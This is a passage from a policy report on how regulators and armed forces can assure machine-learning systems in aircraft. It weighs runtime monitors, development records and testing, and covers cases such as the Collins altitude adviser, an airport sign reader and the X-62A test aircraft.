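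With this arrangement, auditors can once more trace the height requirement to a formula in the monitor, a few lines of code and a set of tests, and structural coverage becomes a useful check again. The same works for other limits that engineers can state in measured quantities, such as the edge of a no-fly zone, the steepest permitted bank or the charge at which the drone must turn for home. Auditors can check all of these without knowing anything about the weights.

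The monitor doesn't ensure that the trained controller performs well. If that controller dived every time it took over, the monitor would keep the drone above 100 meters, but the drone would never finish a mission. The army would still have to measure fuel savings and completed missions statistically. The guarantee depends on the height sensor and on the backup working in every situation where it might take over. Limits can also conflict, for example if climbing away from a hill takes the drone into another aircraft's path.

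For now, EASA doesn't allow developers to lower the assurance level of any part inside an AI constituent. A monitor built into the constituent would therefore not let them treat the network as less critical and provide less evidence for it.

### Why a monitor helps a detector less

A height monitor works because an altimeter measures the quantity in the requirement, independently of the trained controller. The drone has no instrument that detects whether a picture contains a tank, and engineers can't write a conventional program that does so reliably.

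Engineers can still write partial checks. At a height where each pixel covers 25 centimeters of ground, a tank seven meters long is 28 pixels long. A monitor can reject a bounding box 100 pixels long, because the object would be 25 meters long. It would accept a box around an ambulance or a harvester, which are about the size of a tank.

The detector also has no safe fallback equivalent to leveling off and climbing. If the monitor suppresses a doubtful report, troops may miss a real tank, and if it lets the report through, they may attack a bus. The monitor cannot do anything about a tank that the detector never reported.

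A monitor is more useful for limiting what happens after the detector reports a target. The army could require that the system never pass on a target report from within 500 meters of a marked hospital, or that no report reach a weapon without an operator's approval. Ordinary code can enforce both rules, and auditors can trace them to that code. However, the map may omit a hospital, and the operator may approve a wrong report. Testing is still needed to show whether the detector meets its own requirement to find 90 percent of armored vehicles.

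### What a good process adds to a test

American and European regulators give different weight to development records. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA is concerned that the draft standard emphasizes the development process instead of the deployed model. The agency expects developers to set requirements for each system and show that the deployed version meets them. These requirements would cover how closely outputs match the expected ones, how the model behaves inside and outside its domain, its expected error, the statistical confidence in its outputs, its sensitivity to small changes in input, and whether the data span all valid inputs.

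EASA (2026) wrote in a September paper for Asian and Pacific regulators that a model's behavior "cannot be separated from the data and learning process used to develop it".

The FAA has the better argument about what a process can prove. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image classifiers whose development records would be identical except for the random seeds, yet the classifiers differed in how well they handled pixelated pictures. An auditor with perfect records could not have told the better ones from the worse without testing them.

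Process evidence is more useful when tests are weak. In an invented example, four in five of a careful developer's detectors truly find 95 percent of vehicles, and the rest find only 90 percent. Two in five of a careless developer's detectors reach 95 percent. The table gives the chance that a detector from each developer is one that finds 95 percent, before and after it passes a test.

| Test passed | Careful developer | Careless developer |
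|---|---|---|
| None yet | 80% | 40% |
| 22 trials, no misses | 93% | 69% |
| 187 trials, up to 13 misses | 97% | 86% |

The developer's reputation makes a difference of 40 points before any test, 24 after the short test and 11 after the long one. The army could therefore give a good process some weight if it can run only a few test flights, but that weight should shrink as results accumulate. Regulators have little operating experience from which to estimate real figures for trained models.

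Records also provide evidence that scores cannot. They can show that the test pictures were independent of the training pictures, that nobody outside the program could tamper with the dataset, and that the developers tried three versions rather than 300. If the records show that the training pictures include no snow, an auditor has reason to distrust the detector in winter before anyone flies it in those conditions.

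### Which evidence for which claim?

| Approach | Claim it supports | Main cost | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning assurance | The developers controlled data, training and conversion, and the model meets its thresholds. | Work at every stage, which is hard to add afterward | Specialists with access to the developers' data and tools |
| Assurance case | The evidence as a whole justifies a particular use. | Skilled authors and skeptical reviewers, again for each new version | Any careful reader for the argument, specialists for the evidence |
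| Runtime assurance | The system stays within stated limits whatever the model does. | A monitor, a backup, reliable sensors and some lost performance | Conventional software auditors |
| Development records | The tests were fair and the model came from suitable data. | Low if tools keep the records from the start | Auditors with access to the files, who can repeat samples of the work |

Of the four, only runtime assurance can fully replace inspection, and only for limits that conventional software can measure. The drone program should use it for the flight controller. For the detector, the program should spend most of its money on government tests over varied ground, and use a short assurance case to identify the premises those tests don't support. Full learning assurance would cost more, and the army would get much of its benefit by requiring good records in the contract.

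The field has no settled way to combine these methods. *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* describes a review of 329 publications on AI safety assurance. The review found many techniques for testing and constraining models, but called the lack of an integrated framework the most significant gap.

### What section 1533 requires

*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (U.S. Congress, 2025) requires the Department of Defense to develop a common framework for assessing its AI models, with levels of assessment that depend on the risk of each use. The department's chief digital and AI officer leads the team developing it, which is drawn from the services, the combatant commands and the Joint Staff.

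The framework must include performance standards, testing procedures and requirements for documenting how developers built a model. It must also set time periods for validating models, which change boards could use to decide when to repeat an assessment. Congress left the content of the standards to the team, so the law doesn't specify how many trials are enough or whether a program needs an assurance case.

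| Deadline | Step |
|---|---|
| June 1, 2026 | Establish the team |
| January 1, 2027 | Name organizations to lead on particular uses of AI |
| June 1, 2027 | Finish the framework |
| January 1, 2028 | Assess all major AI systems |

As of early December 2026, only the first deadline has passed. The department has to brief the congressional defense committees within 30 days of completing each step, but the section doesn't require it to publish anything. A program office that signs a contract for a detector this winter can't count on having the framework, so it will have to write its own evidence thresholds into the contract.

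The drone may also fall outside the duty to assess existing systems, which covers only "major" ones. A major system must have at least 500 users in the department each year and be tied to an information system whose compromise would have serious effects. A widely used office assistant could reach 500 users in a day, but a detector that helps 300 operators look for targets would have too few to qualify.

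## What have real programs done?

For a program office that has to write its own evidence thresholds, the clearest precedent comes from civil aviation. The FAA has agreed with a supplier on how to approve a neural network that recommends cruising altitudes.

### The Collins altitude adviser

Collins Aerospace's Recommended Cruise Level function suggests the best altitude for a flight. It uses a small neural network in place of a conventional algorithm that needs far more computing. The pilot decides whether to follow the advice, so a mistake would have only minor effects, and the function is at level D. Bezzecchi and colleagues write that it was chosen as a trial because of this low criticality.

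The FAA handled the case through an issue paper, a document it uses to settle questions that its existing rules don't answer. Collins first submitted a white paper with evidence on the network's design and intended operating conditions, on its training data, tools and settings, and on the tests showing that the trained model met its requirements. The approved issue paper records a means of compliance that applies to several of the FAA's technical standard orders, which set minimum performance for aircraft equipment. The network was only one part of a larger software product, but the FAA did not relax its requirements for that reason.

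DO-178C has no objectives for low-level requirements at level D, so the missing trace from requirements to weights was less of an obstacle than it would have been at a higher level. Collins keeps configuration simple by freezing the model. *Certifying the Future* (Evans, 2025) quotes Kyle Ford, a technical fellow at the company, telling a conference panel, "Same input, same output every time." Ford said that Collins worked with the FAA for over a year, although the function "wasn't a new capability" and the goal was to test the approval process.

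The precedent is narrow. A means of compliance is an agreement about which evidence will count, and Bezzecchi and colleagues give no error rate, pass mark or number of test cases. A drone program could copy the white paper's three headings but would still have to choose its own thresholds. Both accounts also rely on people who work for the applicant, Collins, including Cofer, a co-author of the paper.

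### Why a known algorithm makes it easier

When a network replaces an algorithm, the algorithm can supply the right answer for any input, so nobody has to label the test cases. Suppose an altitude adviser uses four quantities: the aircraft's weight, the air temperature, the wind and the distance left to fly. With 50 values of each, there are 50^4, or 6.25 million, combinations. A computer that checks a thousand a second can compare the network with the old algorithm on all of them in under two hours. Engineers can then test more closely spaced values wherever the two disagree.

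Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, go further and correct every disagreement between a network and the table it replaces. They worked with simplified versions of the collision-avoidance tables that engineers compress into networks. The table is the specification, so they ran each network on every entry and stored the entries it got wrong in a small second table. In flight, the software checks the second table first and uses the network only if the situation isn't listed there. If the original table has a million entries and the network gets 97 percent of them right, the second table needs 30,000 entries, and the combination reproduces the original exactly.

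In the best designs, the networks reproduced at least 97 percent of the data. The combined system was almost a thousand times smaller than the original table for horizontal maneuvers, and more than ten times smaller for vertical ones. But the guarantee applies only at the grid points. If the table has entries for aircraft 1,000 and 1,200 feet away, the guarantee doesn't cover an aircraft at 1,100 feet. An earlier study that Christensen and colleagues cite used verification tools to check everything between the points, divided into 304,000 boxes, but only for one pair of aircraft speeds. The full collision-avoidance systems also have up to 10,000 times as many possible situations as the simplified tables.

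No such table or algorithm exists for the drone's detector, so people have to label every test picture, and the labeled pictures will always be a tiny fraction of the possible ones.

### Reading airport signs at level D

In *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel built an airport sign reader for pilots to find out whether developers could meet DO-178C's level D objectives with a real network and real tests. Reading signs is a perception task, like finding tanks. The system in this case study is hypothetical, and no regulator approved it.

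They required the network to find at least 95 percent of signs in normal light and clear visibility, a figure they say they chose arbitrarily. They call this measure precision but divide correct detections by the number of signs present, so it is actually recall. Their data came from a flight simulator, which placed a virtual camera at various distances and angles from signs at four American airports. They kept 500 images and used 30 percent of them for testing. They also took about 50 frames from videos of real aircraft taxiing. On the simulated and real test images combined, the network scored above 99 percent.

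Traceability took little effort. The team treated the written requirements and the training images together as the high-level requirements, and colleagues reviewed both. The team sorted the test images into folders named after the requirement each group tested, so a reviewer could see at once whether any requirement had no test.

The result is weak evidence of performance. Dmitriev and colleagues shuffled the simulated images before dividing them, so views of the same sign could end up in both the training and test sets. They also added training images and fixed problems until the test score was high enough, so the test set was no longer independent of development. The real frames are a better check, but there are only 50 of them. If each frame showed one sign and the network found them all, that would demonstrate a detection rate of about 95.5 percent with 90 percent confidence, barely above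 the requirement. With one miss, the figure would be 92.4 percent. Dmitriev and colleagues acknowledge that they wanted to demonstrate the concept and didn't attempt exhaustive testing. The study shows that a developer can fill in every line of the level D compliance table, and that doing so may require little evidence of performance.

### The same task at level C

The level C version, with its two networks and a monitor that compares them, had to satisfy stricter objectives. Dmitriev and colleagues count five of these, including the trace to high-level requirements, as justified by the two-network design, but their compliance table gives that justification for only four. The fifth is an analysis of how parts of the code pass data and control to one another. They write in the table that traditional methods would work for it, but they left source-code checks out of the study.

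The monitor's threshold also needs checking. It was chosen from the distribution of overlaps between the two networks' boxes, which is reported to have a mean of 0.66 and a standard deviation of 0.54. These figures cannot both be right, because overlap lies between 0 and 1, and with a mean of 0.66 the standard deviation can be at most about 0.47. This may be only a misprint, but a regulator would have to resolve it before relying on the threshold, because the monitor is the reason for accepting the missing trace.

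### Does configuration management need to change?

Neither sign study analyzes DO-178C's objectives for configuration management. The level C study justifies this by citing a 2022 follow-up by Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel. The level D study cites the team's earlier analysis of the standard, in which Dmitriev and colleagues argue that these objectives are "technology-agnostic". They say developers can meet them for a trained model at any assurance level using traditional methods, though large datasets may need special attention. They write that configuration management includes identifying data, establishing baselines, controlling changes and archiving.

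The argument is sound for identification and baselines. A hash identifies a weights file as well as it does source code, and a program can baseline dataset version 7 and detector 3.2 just as it would a drawing. The level D team identified, versioned and baselined its data and reported no trouble doing so.

Programmers commonly track code with a system called Git, which works well for text but can slow down or reach its limits with large collections of images. To archive the images in the level C study, the team added an extension called DVC, which stores them on a separate server while Git tracks a small text file that refers to them. The team also kept the two networks' datasets in separate repositories so that images couldn't leak from one to the other. This use of configuration management directly supported the safety argument, because the two networks are less likely to make the same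 mistakes if they learned from different data.

The argument falls short on change control. A developer can log, review and approve a new weights file by the usual procedure, but the reviewer can't predict its effects by reading it. Treating training images as requirements helps a little, because adding 2,000 pictures of harvesters then changes the requirements, and a contractor could hardly call that a minor change. But if the developers retrain on the same pictures with a new random seed, every weight may change even though the requirements haven't. The objectives can stay as they are if reviewers also compare the old and new models' behavior.

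### A vehicle detector on paper

An academic project is closer to the drone. In *Approach Towards Semi-Automated Certification for Low Criticality ML-Enabled Airborne Applications*, Sridhar, Gupta and colleagues (2025) trained Air Sight, a detector that distinguishes military from civilian vehicles seen from reconnaissance aircraft. They place it at level D, though they note that its output may influence tactical decisions.

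One method gives a project separate scores from 0 to 100 for development, verification, quality assurance and configuration management. A weighted average of the four scores determines a level of confidence. The configuration management process includes regular audits, which check that changes meet the system's standards and don't make the operator's job harder.

Trying the method on Air Sight exposed several problems. Some pictures had no record of the light or weather, the detector performed worse with noise and in changed surroundings, and its training data didn't represent some of the vehicles it encountered. The project also had no structured way to handle updates after certification, which Sridhar and colleagues attribute to its experimental nature.

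Averaging could hide that kind of gap. If the four processes count equally and a project scores 95 on three of them and 40 on configuration management, its average is 81, which the scheme labels "Strong Assurance". An army that used such a score should also set a minimum for each process, because testing one version well doesn't help if nobody controls which version flies.

### New software overnight

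The US Air Force has let machine-learning agents fly the X-62A, a heavily modified two-seat F-16 fighter that belongs to its Test Pilot School. On 12 test flights in December 2022, agents from two research programs, one at the Air Force Research Laboratory and one at DARPA (the Pentagon's advanced research agency), flew combat maneuvers against simulated opponents. In September 2023, agents flew the X-62A against an F-16 with a human pilot.

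The software changed far faster than the Air Force's standard 94-day change process allows. Kohler (2024) reports in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* that more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software were changed over 21 flights, or nearly 5,000 lines per flight. Colonel James Valpiani, the school's commandant, told Aerospace America that engineers often made changes overnight and uploaded them while the aircraft was taxiing or in the air. DARPA also switched between versions of the agents during the flights.

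This was possible because the aircraft's system of "safety trips", which the Air Force proved in the late 1990s, did not change. The system monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one of them, the system disconnects the experimental controls, steadies the aircraft and gives control to a human safety pilot, according to The Air Current, an aviation news outlet. "So we left those alone, which is hugely important," said Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot. An official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory said the trips let its team update agents from flight data and fly them again within hours.

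The Air Force kept a fixed configuration baseline for the safeguard and let the agents change. To approve a new agent, engineers then have to show only that the trips and the safety pilot can cope if it flies badly, which is a much smaller claim than that it flies well. Gray said that every test point was "low risk", meaning no riskier than normal flying in an F-16.

The safety pilots never had to take over during the dogfights, but they can't have been the main protection at every moment. The aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other in nose-to-nose passes at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they would have covered that distance in about 1.1 seconds. Safety in such cases has to depend largely on planning. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022), a hazard analysis of a neural-network controller for this kind of test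 aircraft, limits flights to daylight and good visibility and requires the team to plan every scenario in advance and try it in simulation.

The Air Force's accounts don't identify the official or board that approved each new agent, or the tests an agent had to pass on the ground. They also don't show how well the agents fought, because the Air Force and DARPA have not disclosed how often the agents won. A program that adopted the same arrangement would have a way to test agents safely, but would still need evidence that an agent performs well before fielding it.

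Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* describes tests in April 2026 in which an agent used live data from an infrared sensor to intercept another aircraft. In parallel tests, engineers installed an outside company's agent and tested new rules to keep autonomous aircraft within limits set by the user. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Edwards AFB upgrades X-62 VISTA into open autonomy testbed with live sensors* reports 27 autonomous intercepts over eight flights. If those were 27 independent attempts without a failure, they would demonstrate a success rate of at least about 92 percent with 90 percent confidence. But the article doesn't give the number of attempts, and intercepts on the same flight share weather, crew and target.

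### What Britain asks for

British policy focuses more on the system around the model. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936, is a directive on how the ministry develops and uses AI. The entry *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence (UK MoD)* in AGORA, a database of AI policies, lists five principles that the ministry's AI must follow: human centricity, responsibility, understanding, reliability, and the mitigation of bias and harm. The directive also gives guidance on quality, safety, security and assurance.

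Related guidance for industry recommends model cards as an auditable record, according to the law firm Burges Salmon, but warns that they don't show enough of the risks or of the system in which the model works. It says suppliers should add data cards and system cards, with the system cards serving as a "single source of truth" about system-level risks. The American test guidebook is less cautious and claims that a well-written model card should be enough.

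The UK Ministry of Defence's general policy on configuration, *MOD policy for configuration management (JSP 945)* (2018), is older than its AI directive and was last updated in July 2022. It applies to organizations that buy and support military equipment, which are expected to ensure that products conform to their requirements and to control changes to approved baselines. A trained model in a British drone would presumably come under both policies, so the project would have to work out for itself how a baseline applies to weights and training data.

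The Military Aviation Authority (2025), which regulates British military flying, states in a notice on AI that it cannot yet prescribe how to resolve the technical difficulties "without architectural mitigation", meaning safeguards in the design of the surrounding system. It also wants the system's safety case to include all risks associated with the AI and to reflect the uncertainty in any attempt to quantify them. A contractor who reports a detection rate of 93 percent should therefore also report how uncertain that figure is, for example by stating how many independent flights it came from.

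### Where are the audit reports?

The Air Force's accounts of the X-62A and the papers on the Collins network and the sign reader report no functional or physical configuration audit. This is unsurprising because programs normally audit an item when its development ends. The X-62A's agents were research software that changed from flight to flight, and the sign reader was never a product.

A lack of public audit records would mean little for weapons and sensors too. An audit report lists how well an item performs and where it falls short, and armed forces have good reason to keep that information secret. An outsider can't conclude from the lack of a public report that a program skipped its audit, but also can't assume that auditors counted misses sensibly or checked the hash of the tested version.

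To serve as a precedent, a published audit would have to include at least the wording of the requirement, the numbers of trials and failures, and a way to identify the version tested. An announcement that a system's AI "passed its tests" contains none of these.

### A frozen model, a narrow task and a safeguard

| Case | Model in use | Task | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collins network | Frozen after verification | Recommending a cruising altitude | The pilot decides |
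| Sign reader, level C | Frozen after training | Reading signs 10 to 16 meters away at three airports | A conventional monitor blocks the output if two networks disagree |
| Air Sight | Fixed during operation | Classifying vehicles seen from reconnaissance aircraft | Human operators oversee the results |
| X-62A agents | Replaced between flights and sometimes during them | Planned test engagements | Safety trips and a safety pilot |

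Each of these features makes up for something lost without inspection. Freezing the model keeps old test results valid. A narrow task allows a test of reasonable size to cover more of the conditions that matter. The safeguard limits the harm from errors the tests missed.

The drone's detector has the first feature if the army insists on it. Its task is much wider than reading signs at three airports, and an enemy will try to widen it further by changing how vehicles look. Its main safeguard is an operator who can reject a false alarm but may never learn of a tank that the detector missed. The Collins case involved a much easier problem, so it does not justify the same confidence in this detector.

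The X-62A is a partial exception to the frozen model because engineers replaced its agents so often. Other projects have gone further and let the controls adapt in flight. Dmitriev and colleagues cite NASA's 2007 report on a modified F-15 whose neural-network flight controls adapted to a simulated failure of a stabilator, one of the movable tail surfaces. Lockheed Martin has also tested adaptive controls on the X-62A, and its *Skunk Works® Demos Revolutionary Adaptive Flight Control* links them to machine learning. These controls may be another exception, but an adaptive controller can adjust ordinary settings in flight without changing any trained weights.
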